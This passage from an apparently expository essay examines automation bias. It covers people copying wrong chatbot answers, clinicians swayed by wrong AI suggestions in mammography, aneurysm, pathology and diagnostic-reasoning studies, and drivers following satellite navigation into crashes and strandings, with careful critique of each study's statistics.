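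Questions that the model gets wrong expose unchecked acceptance, just as the failures that Skitka planted did. The design can show that people accept a made-up answer instead of admitting they don't know, and that some abandon a better answer of their own.

The study cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, or whether chatbots make people less accurate overall. Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about the character's car but were often right on the others, so a participant using one of them might well have done better than someone working alone. The researchers also note that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

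The experiments also do not show that AI was the reason, because, like Skitka's, they had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed when IBM Think reported on it. Capraro told the publication that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. But that comparison relies on earlier studies, in which people typically began with their own estimate. Someone who has no idea what car a character drives has no estimate to combine with the advice. Copying an answer is also the quickest way through a survey, and the base payment was 30 pence, although that alone would not explain why people felt so sure.

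As in Benk and Miller's puzzles, a threshold may have moved. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the point at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their data do not show whether this happens because people trust the system, because committing to an answer takes less effort, or because a fluent reply stops them from noticing their own doubt.

### Whether it is reasonable to trust a fluent source

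One could object that none of this is a bias. Fluent, detailed and confident sources are usually better informed than halting ones, and a person who ignored that would make more mistakes. The objection runs together two reasons for trust, and a little probability separates them. Write "odds" for the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. After one notices a cue such as fluency,

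new odds = old odds × (how often right answers have the cue ÷ how often wrong answers have it).

Suppose that 100 people are asked about a rash and 50 of them know what it is. If 40 of those who know speak fluently about it, but only 10 of those who don't, a fluent speaker has an 80 per cent chance of being right. Now suppose that 95 per cent of a chatbot's answers are fluent, whether they are right or wrong. The user can't judge from fluency whether an answer is right, and has only the system's general record to go on.

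For real systems the ratio seems to be close to 1, and it may be above 1 for some systems and below 1 for others. The discrimination scores near 0.6 in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments imply that people could learn a little from the ordinary text of an answer about whether it was right. The finding that made-up answers sound less confident than genuine ones implies the same. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier research on English-language models, which found that they were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. One proposed explanation is that their training data contain many questions and answers from online forums. Habits that people form by listening to other people are a poor guide when the relation between confidence and accuracy changes from one system to the next.

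Chatbots' general record supports the objection much more strongly. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in February 2026. The best answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, though they did 11 to 13 per cent worse on free-response questions. Someone whose own chance of being right is 28 per cent should follow such a system, and an average confidence of 76 would be modest. The participants in the film experiments did not know which model they were consulting, so they may have expected it to be as good as the chatbots they knew.

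However, a model that is accurate on average can still do worse on some questions and for some users. The film questions were hard for the model because few people write about such details online, which an ordinary user has no reason to consider. MIT News reported a study in which older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were sometimes less accurate for users with weaker English or less formal education. Those users can't tell from a published accuracy score or from polished writing that the answers they get are less accurate.

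The effect of money is also hard to reconcile with the idea that participants had reasonably estimated how often the system was right. If they thought its answers were right about three times in four, a reward for accuracy should have made them follow it at least as often. Instead, they consulted it less and got more answers right, with the same advice and the same knowledge of films. At least some of them had reasons to doubt the system but acted on them only when a wrong answer cost 10 cents.

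## Clinical diagnosis: what a wrong suggestion does to a doctor's judgement

In experiments, wrong AI suggestions change doctors' diagnoses, even though doctors should be better able to catch them than the people who copied an AI model's answers about films. Those people had little else to go on, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram has the image and years of training in how to read it. Some of the experiments compare each doctor's judgement with and without the system, and a few track where the doctor looks, which gives some idea of how wrong suggestions change diagnoses.

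### How a suggestion changes a reading

If the system's marks are on the screen when a doctor opens a scan, the doctor sees them before forming an opinion. The marks direct the search to particular places, and the doctor may give more weight to findings there that fit the suggestion. Once the doctor has found something to agree with, or noticed that the system flagged nothing, he or she has less reason to keep looking. None of the experiments described here covers the whole sequence, but there is some evidence for each part.

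*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared two ways of using a computer's marks on mammograms. Some participants saw the marks from the start, while others searched without help, then saw the marks and confirmed or changed their answer. Those who searched alone first missed fewer cancers overall, with little or no increase in false alarms. But early marks strongly influence people, which helps when the marks are right. In those cases, people who had the marks from the start missed 6 per cent of cancers, compared with 11 per cent for those who searched alone first.

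Eye-tracking shows that AI support changes where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate overall with an AI system than without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the 12 radiologists spent about the same time on each case with or without the system, but with it they looked at the tumours for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 and spent less time on the rest of the breast. This helps if the system has marked the only tumour, but it could lead them to miss one elsewhere.

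A suggestion that agrees with the doctor can also make existing evidence seem stronger. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had radiology residents assess mammograms alone and then again with AI. According to Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the ten residents changed their classification in 9.7 per cent of readings and their confidence in 19.2 per cent, mostly upwards. When only their confidence changed, they attributed this to trust in the system 83.4 per cent of the time, rather than to anything new they had seen in the image.

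Some of that extra confidence was justified, because these residents had formed their own view before the system gave them a second opinion. But if a doctor sees the suggestion first and then notices a faint shadow at the spot the system marked, the shadow may look suspicious partly because of the mark. The doctor feels that two separate readings agree, even though the system's reading influenced the doctor's.

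The best evidence that a suggestion can make a doctor stop searching early comes from cases where the system marked nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 healthy women in whom it had marked something. For the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the system. Their eyes also settled on fewer spots per second (0.44 instead of 0.47).

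Some readers who missed a cancer probably looked at the tumour and decided that it was harmless because the system had not marked it. The study's lead author, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), attributes the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But cases without any marks took a median of 25 seconds, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so the change in eye movements comes to less than one pause per case. That can hardly explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had caught alone.

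The results for healthy women whose mammograms the system had falsely marked support this interpretation. The readers correctly cleared a median of 21 per cent of these women when working alone and 39 per cent with the system. On one normal mammogram, the system displayed two marks with a suspicion score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious in it when working alone, but only two did with the system. They may have found the low scores reassuring. For both the missed cancers and the false marks, the readers reported suspicious findings less often with the system, which is consistent with their having begun to demand more evidence. But everyone read without the system first, so their standards could also have shifted between sessions for some other reason.

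*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern. With AI support, the average time to double-read an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds, sensitivity fell by 7 per cent, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose by 28 per cent.

### Radiologists with a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists wrong suggestions about how to classify mammograms. Radiologists use a standard scale, BI-RADS, on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. The category largely determines the next step, such as routine screening, an early follow-up or a biopsy.

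Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
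| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups scored within three points of one another. A hospital that tested the system only on cases it classified correctly would conclude that an inexperienced radiologist using AI was as good as a very experienced one. Experience made a difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists were then wrong more often than right. They had over 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

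These striking figures are easy to misread. Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare the results with reading without AI. The table therefore compares mammograms that had right suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, and the difference combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have classified 60 per cent of mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

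The harm is hard to measure without a baseline, but it is not in doubt. The wrong suggestions did no harm only if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right in just 19.8 per cent of those cases on their own. Even a beginner in radiology should do better than that, since picking one of five categories at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

Simulating the AI also limits what the experiment shows. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and presented them in a realistic interface with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that highlights parts of the image. This let them control when the advice was wrong, but real software makes its own kinds of mistakes. Some are obviously wrong to a radiologist, while others occur on images that would also confuse one. Doctors might catch more of the first kind and fewer of the second.

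The system was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The total harm depends heavily on this rate. If the inexperienced radiologists behaved as in the table, they would be right in 61.7 per cent of cases with a system that erred 30 per cent of the time, and in 76.7 per cent with one that erred 5 per cent of the time. But a radiologist who meets frequent errors has more chances to become suspicious, so each error might do more harm in a hospital where errors are rare. Nobody's treatment depended on the readings in the experiment, and doctors may take more care when it does. Sánchez concludes from the experiment that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not estimate the effect in routine screening.

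Screening with real AI systems went well in the largest trial that Sánchez reviews, a Swedish one with 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two people. The rate of cancers that came to light between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. It should have been higher with AI if readers had become dangerously relaxed about images that the system left unmarked. The lower total could still include some cancers that a reader would have caught without AI, offset by a larger number that the system helped to find.

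### Real false alarms

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst, and about 2 per cent of people have one in the brain. With a condition this rare, even good software produces more false alarms than real finds. Suppose a program detects 95 per cent of aneurysms and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it will find 19 of the 20 aneurysms and raise 49 false alarms. Radiologists who use it must spend much of their time dismissing false alarms.

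*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists for automation bias using a commercial system and its real mistakes. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with under a year of neuroradiology experience, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were specialist neuroradiologists. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The researchers first showed the readers five examples in which the software was right, to build their trust, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

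Unlike Dratsch's study, this one compares each reader's judgements of the same blood vessel with and without the false mark. Each group made 30 judgements without the software and 30 with it. The residents rated the vessel "certainly" free of an aneurysm 19 times without the software and 7 times with it. For the board-certified radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. For the neuroradiologists, it was 19 both times. With the software, the residents also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the harmless findings, up from 9 without it. Each scan would mean another appointment and months of worry for a patient with nothing wrong.

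The same software helped the residents a great deal. They found 69 per cent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, and their average reading time fell from 228 to 164 seconds per scan. Many of the readers thought a missed aneurysm was much worse than a false alarm. If so, it is reasonable for a resident to accept some false marks in order to miss nothing. The software found every aneurysm here, but it may not always do so. Many readers assumed that the company had designed it to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook.

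On average, the neuroradiologists resisted every false mark, while the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were wrong in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Three neuroradiologists are too few to settle the matter, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a specialist who knows what a vascular loop looks like can inspect the marked spot and recognise one. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole examination, and neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, so radiologists often have nothing as definite to check it against.

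When the system marks nothing, the reader has even less to check. The screening readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience. With the system, they judged falsely marked images better than they had judged the same images without it, but they missed many more of the cancers it had not marked. Expertise seems to protect doctors best when the system marks something they can examine.

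### The right diagnosis and the wrong plan

Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by AI even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. A doctor may therefore act on a suggestion without believing it, and an experiment that records only the diagnosis would not detect this.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases written with ChatGPT. The cases described the findings in text, so the experiment did not test how the residents read images. Each case included a percentage labelled as the AI's estimate of cancer risk. This estimate either agreed with expert opinion or differed from it by enough to put the patient in another risk group. For each case, the residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

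Ten of the residents were in their first three years, and ten were more advanced and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The early-stage residents chose the right plan in 77.3 per cent of cases with a good estimate and 45.3 per cent with a misleading one. The advanced residents' rate barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. When the estimate for a cancer was too low, early-stage residents chose the right plan in 12 of 25 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was right. Caution or fear of a lawsuit can't explain this drop, because the wrong estimate led them to do less for a patient with cancer.

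In 93 cases with a misleading estimate, residents understood the findings and chose the right category, but in 18 of these (19.4 per cent) they still changed the plan to follow the estimate. They also reported much lower confidence in the misleading estimates than in the good ones, so they often sensed that something was wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues call this a delegation of responsibility, with the estimate serving as psychological reassurance.

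They also report that only 4.3 per cent of evaluations paired the wrong category with the right plan, and take the contrast as evidence that plans are more vulnerable than classifications. But the 4.3 per cent does not fit their own totals. Residents given misleading estimates chose the right plan 101 times and the right category 93 times. If 18 of those 93 went with a wrong plan, at most 75 decisions were right on both counts, so at least 26 of the 150 must have paired a wrong category with a right plan. The 19.4 per cent may still be correct, but it is weak evidence that plans are easier to sway than diagnoses.

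### The pull on a number, and the effect of hurry

A suggestion can also shift a judgement without changing the decision. In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues had experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in microscope images, and measured this shift separately from the errors the suggestions caused.

Some genetic tests are reliable only if at least 25 per cent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage and sends an unsuitable sample, the test may miss a mutation that would have affected the treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25 per cent. Suppose the true figure is 65 per cent, and an expert who first estimated 60 moves to 50 after seeing the system's estimate of 40. The expert has been anchored and is now further from the truth, but the experiment doesn't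 count this as automation bias because the new estimate is still above 25 per cent. If the true figure is 28 per cent and a wrong estimate from the system moves an expert from 30 to 22, the shift is smaller, but it counts as automation bias because the expert now wrongly judges the sample unsuitable.

In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts followed the system and moved their estimate across the 25 per cent line. The system corrected them in 29 of these and led them to give up a correct answer in 38, so by this standard the changes did more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell with the system's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time. Whether the software is a success depends on whether the patient needs an accurate percentage or a correct yes or no.

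The experts could usually tell good advice from bad to some degree, since the system's poor estimates influenced them less than its good ones, but the poor estimates still had some influence. The system did badly on about half of the images, partly because they came from collections other than the one its developers had trained it on.

The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images, and this time pressure raised the weight they gave the system's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. Errors in the overturned answers averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but each average comes from only 19 answers, so the difference might not hold up in a larger experiment. Across all answers, time pressure increased the average error by about half a point with the system and by 1.7 points without it. A tired pathologist at the end of a long list would often be right to lean on the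 software.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a ten-second countdown is an odd substitute for clinical pressure, which in practice comes from the number of cases waiting. A doctor with a long list can still spend an extra minute on a case that looks strange.

More experienced experts relied on the system less. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, those with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, other things being equal. Experts who were confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less, but confidence while using the system went with more reliance. It is unclear which came first, since an expert might rely on the system because they feel sure of the answer, or feel sure because their answer now matches the system's. A hospital could not safely treat a doctor's confidence as a sign that they had checked the system's suggestion.

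### Written advice from a language model

A mark on a scan shows a doctor where to look, while ChatGPT gives a diagnosis with reasons, in a fluent style that readers outside medicine find convincing. Physicians' knowledge of the subject might make them more careful than those readers, and training in the weaknesses of language models might make them more careful still.

Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half were offered the model's own recommendations, and the other half were offered a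 set in which the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

Three physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the scoring as designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

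The two average scores differ by 11.6 points, but the trial reports a difference of 14.0. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put stronger ones in one of them. If those who received flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others given the same advice, the raw gap would understate the harm by that amount, and the model would add it back. The abstract does not list the factors in the model, so the nature of the imbalance is unclear. This matters little to the conclusion, because the uncertainty range around the adjusted figure, 8.3 to 19.7 points, includes the raw gap.

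Both figures are averages over six cases, but only three of those cases included flawed advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 23 points. That gap also includes physicians who never looked at the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

Sánchez points out that every participant had received the training, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. They might also have lost 14 points, or many more, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless.

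Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection, that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The trial compared wrong and right advice from ChatGPT, so it shows that the quality of advice matters, which few people would have doubted. Calling the result automation bias makes a further claim about how physicians treat machines, which this comparison does not test.

A trial could settle this by including a control group that receives the same flawed recommendations, presented as the opinion of an equally competent colleague. Skitka's experiment also lacked such a group. Another group, given no advice, would show how much of the 14 points was harm from the flawed advice and how much was the lack of the good advice that the comparison group received.

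Sánchez describes an experiment of roughly this kind, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. On this evidence, the objection is largely correct, at least for physicians diagnosing a case.

Even so, the practical problem remains, because software can offer a second opinion on every case, including those a doctor wouldn't take to a colleague, and the same mistake can reach every doctor who uses it. If the objection is right, doctors need practice in testing any advice against the patient in front of them, whether it comes from a person or from software.

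### When doctors reject good advice

A doctor can also do harm by ignoring the system. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied this in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. The early signs of this cancer are hard to see, even for specialists. Twenty-two endoscopists judged videos of the gullet with and without an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas.

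In 16 per cent of the decisions, the endoscopist gave a wrong diagnosis although the system was right. In 1.9 per cent, a wrong suggestion led the endoscopist to give up a correct diagnosis. The system was right far more often than it was wrong, so there were many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The full counts therefore give a fairer comparison of under-reliance and over-reliance than these percentages, which differ about eightfold.

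| | First diagnosis right, kept | First diagnosis right, abandoned | First diagnosis wrong, corrected | First diagnosis wrong, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (880 decisions) | 629 | 11 | 86 | 154 |
| AI wrong (154 decisions) | 50 | 20 | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists changed their minds in 86 of 240 cases (36 per cent) when they were wrong and the system was right, and in 20 of 70 cases (29 per cent) when they were right and the system was wrong. They were therefore only slightly more willing to accept good advice than bad. They had trouble telling when to trust the system, rather than trusting it too much or too little in general.

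Most of the 16 per cent were people who kept a wrong first diagnosis. Roser and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, but the counts cannot show the reason. The highlighting sometimes flickered on and off, and in 82 per cent of the successful corrections it stayed on screen for more than three seconds. Some endoscopists may have doubted or missed an unsteady signal. In interviews, endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the system, except that it "did not feel right". They rated its predictions as fairly trustworthy in a survey, so they had no general objection to it.

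The system's help raised the endoscopists' share of correct diagnoses from about 69 to 74 per cent, while the system alone was right in 85 per cent of cases. On these videos, a doctor with complete automation bias would therefore have outperformed the doctors who used their own judgement by about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have led to correct diagnoses in about 16 per cent more cases, but this overstates the gain because the endoscopists would also have lost the 55 cases in which they were right and the system was wrong.

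Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half the physicians used GPT-4, and half used only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone, but they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

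Sánchez argues that a mark on a scan is easy to check because the doctor only has to look at the marked spot. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so a physician who can't do that reasoning reliably has to decide on other grounds whether to trust the model. No trial has tested this idea directly, but it would explain why some physicians accept a language model's errors and others ignore it when it is right.

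## Navigation: following directions when the road says otherwise

Drivers have followed satellite navigation onto beaches, railway tracks and tidal mud, even though they can see the road through the windscreen. Their check seems easier than that of a physician reading a chatbot's diagnosis. Much of the difficulty comes from turn-by-turn guidance, in which the device chooses the whole route and the driver carries out one instruction at a time.

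A driver who has planned a journey on a map knows roughly what to expect, such as twenty minutes on the main road, then a river, then the town. An instruction to turn onto a farm track would conflict with that plan and make the driver stop and think. A driver who has only typed in a destination has no such plan to check the instruction against. When the device announces a right turn, this driver can see whether there is a road on the right, but not whether it leads anywhere sensible.

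Sometimes the directions are correct but the destination is wrong. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) describes a group of skiers who wanted to reach La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived in Plagne, a town in southern France 715 km away. Each turn was presumably correct for the destination set in the device. The skiers would have needed a rough idea of which way the Alps were to notice the mistake.

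A strange instruction can also lead drivers to think the device has better information than they do. A British couple and their children took an unsealed road in the Australian outback because they thought the device was directing them along a shortcut. Torrential rain turned the road to mud, and they were stranded for four days.

Drivers who think this way are usually right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a device gives 10,000 instructions, of which 10 are wrong, and 8 of those 10 look odd to the driver. Suppose 200 correct instructions also look odd, because they lead down back lanes or around a traffic jam the driver can't see. Then only 8 of the 208 odd-looking instructions, or about 4 per cent, are wrong. Whether to stop and check depends on how much time a mistake would waste. If a check takes one minute and always reveals a mistake, it is worth making whenever following a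 wrong instruction would waste more than 26 minutes on average (208 ÷ 8). A wrong turn in a suburb wastes less time than that, but a check is well worth making when a mistake could mean four days in the outback.

The device can also hide evidence that something has gone wrong. Satellite positions are often slightly off, so navigation software moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on its map, a technique called map matching. The screen can therefore show the car where it should be even when it is somewhere else. Lin and colleagues think this probably contributed to three incidents in which someone drove along a railway track beside a road, and to a few in which drivers took the wrong side of a divided road, all of them in the evening.

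Designers could return some of the route planning to drivers. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation, reports that researchers at the University of St. Gallen suggest the system should give drivers more information about the routes it proposes and let them choose. Drivers need the information as well as the choice. A Canadian couple in Lin and colleagues' collection chose the "shortest path" option in rural Nevada, but the device did not warn them that the route included a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

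### A collection of 158 incidents

No authority seems to keep a record of accidents in which navigation devices played a part. Lin and colleagues asked several police departments and safety agencies before turning to a method from public health, where researchers use news reports to study rare events. They searched a news database for stories in English published from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. Many were opinion columns or repeat reports of the same event, which left 158 separate incidents.

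Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified each incident. Their agreement scores on 40 articles that both had classified ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crash involving a single vehicle | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
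| Stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespassing | 5 |

Fifty-two people died in 44 of the incidents. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57 per cent of the crashes, compared with 15 per cent in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. Vehicles hit buildings, walls, guardrails or overhead bridges in 42 per cent of the crashes, compared with less than 2 per cent in the American sample. One would expect this pattern if navigation devices were sending large vehicles down narrow roads.

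The articles gave enough detail to identify a technical cause in about 120 cases. In 64 of these, the device's map included the road but had missing or incorrect information about it. The problem was most often with a physical characteristic such as the road's width or surface (30 cases), followed by the clearance height under a bridge (17 cases). Lin and colleagues state in their summary that missing data on road characteristics contributed to over 24 per cent of the incidents. That percentage is based on the roughly 120 cases with an identified cause; the same 30 cases make up 19 per cent of all 158 incidents. Only five cases were attributed to roads missing from the map. Lin and colleagues suspect that mapping companies add roads faster than they add the information needed to route traffic along them safely.

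Missing data explains why a device gave bad directions, but not why the driver followed them. A device with no clearance heights will send a tall lorry towards a low bridge, though the driver can often see a height sign and always see the bridge. A device with no record that a road is unpaved will send a family car down it, though the driver will notice the surface within a few metres. The published analysis sorts incidents by the device's error because it aims to improve devices. Studying automation bias would also require knowing what each driver could see.

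Where the articles identified the driver as local or non-local, 78 per cent of incidents involved drivers from outside the area. Only 63 per cent of the incidents, about 100, included this information. Lin and colleagues also point out that people use navigation more when they are away from home. If 78 per cent of all journeys with navigation took place away from home, visitors would be in no more danger per journey than locals. It is still plausible that visitors are in more danger, because local knowledge is often the only evidence that the directions are wrong. One driver who ended up in a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay".

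News reports are a biased source for several reasons. Journalists are more likely to cover deaths than inconveniences, so the share of fatal incidents is probably too high. But Lin and colleagues note that some deaths may be missed, because a driver who dies alone may leave no sign that a navigation device was involved. A lorry wedged under a bridge also makes a better satnav story than a car that ran into the one in front, which may account for some of the difference from ordinary crashes. Drivers who have made an embarrassing mistake also have a reason to blame the device. The collection comes almost entirely from five English-speaking countries.

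The most serious gap for the study of automation bias is that people who refuse a bad instruction seldom make the news. *Wrong turn?*, the Indian newspaper Mint's account of several navigation mishaps, includes one exception. A traveller heading for Delhi followed Google Maps off the highway and along an unpaved road to the edge of a pond, then stopped when the app directed the car straight on. Nobody knows how many such refusals there are for each car that ends up in the water, so the 158 incidents can't be used to estimate how often drivers follow wrong directions when they could know better.

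### The bridge over Snow Creek

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson, 47, was driving through Hickory, North Carolina, following Google Maps home from his daughter's ninth birthday party. The route led over a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. His Jeep fell about 20 feet into the creek below, and he drowned.

The driver was in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, in the dark and rain. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the edge of the collapsed bridge, according to an Associated Press report carried by WHYY, *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023). The Highway Patrol said barricades normally stood there but had been removed after vandals damaged them, as reported in Mahoning Matters' *Dad of 2 died after driving off collapsed bridge, family says* (2023). Neither the state nor the local authorities maintained the bridge, and the company that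 had developed the area had dissolved.

In September 2023, Paxson's widow sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the owners allegedly responsible for the bridge and the land. The family alleges that several people had told Google about the collapse. In September 2020, one resident used the "suggest an edit" feature to report that the app was directing drivers over the bridge. Google confirmed in November 2020 that it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family alleges that nothing further happened, and that the app still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, six months after the death. The local station WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots and found that MapQuest showed a break in the road while Google Maps did not.

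When the family sued, Google expressed sympathy and said that its goal was to provide accurate routes and that it was reviewing the lawsuit. The account of the warnings is therefore the family's, though emails in the court filing support it.

On the facts reported, nothing Paxson could see contradicted the directions until it was too late, so this was not the blind trust in a machine that many people would call it. A friend at the party who gave him the same route from memory would have sent him to the same place. MapQuest and people who lived nearby had the correct information, but it was only available to a driver with some reason and opportunity to consult it, and someone driving ten minutes home does not normally compare two maps first.

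A slower driver might have seen the edge in the headlights. But anyone on an unlit road in the rain needs that caution, with or without a navigation device, so a lack of it would not make the death an example of automation bias. It may matter in court, because North Carolina recognises contributory negligence, the victim's own carelessness, as a defence, according to McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father’s Death* (2023). A barrier or a corrected map could have saved Paxson, whereas a campaign telling drivers to be more sceptical of their phones would have done little to help him.

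### Ignored evidence, hidden danger and distraction

The drivers in these stories make different mistakes, though newspapers tend to present them all as warnings against blindly following GPS. Some drivers see that the road contradicts the directions and go on anyway, which is an error of commission. Others, like Paxson, follow wrong directions with nothing in sight to contradict them. Still others crash because they are looking at the device, and the directions may be correct.

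A recent case in Seattle comes close to a pure error of commission, at least at the start. According to IBTimes UK's *70-Year-Old Washington Woman Drove SUV on Train Tracks in Shocking Footage* (2026), a 70-year-old woman following her navigation system turned onto the city's light rail tracks during the evening rush hour on 2 June 2026. She drove over the ballast and rails and up an elevated concrete ramp for about 365 metres before her car got stuck some 30 feet above the street, just short of a station. Nobody was hurt, and police confirmed that she was sober. The rails were visible, and a driver without a device would hardly have taken them for a road.

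Trust in the device may not explain the whole journey. According to the same report, she panicked after the wrong turn and believed that she could only keep going forward. She may therefore have known over the 365 metres that the directions were wrong, but not known how to get out. Her error of commission was the turn, and the rest was a frightened attempt to cope with it. Such turns are not especially rare. In 2018 the Long Island Rail Road counted 21 cases of motorists who drove onto its tracks and said their GPS had sent them there, though the count depends on the motorists' own accounts.

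An Amazon delivery driver heading for Foulness Island in England took a van onto the Broomway, a footpath about six miles long across tidal mudflats in the Thames Estuary. The coastguard advises people to walk it only with a guide who knows the flats. *GPS error leaves Amazon driver stranded on Britain’s deadliest tidal path*, in The Indian Express, reports that the van remained there through high tide and that a farmer later towed it out. The driver was unharmed. Because the van went onto the flats in the evening, it is hard to be sure how much mud and water the driver could see when turning off, but after that the driver would have seen and felt that this was not a road.

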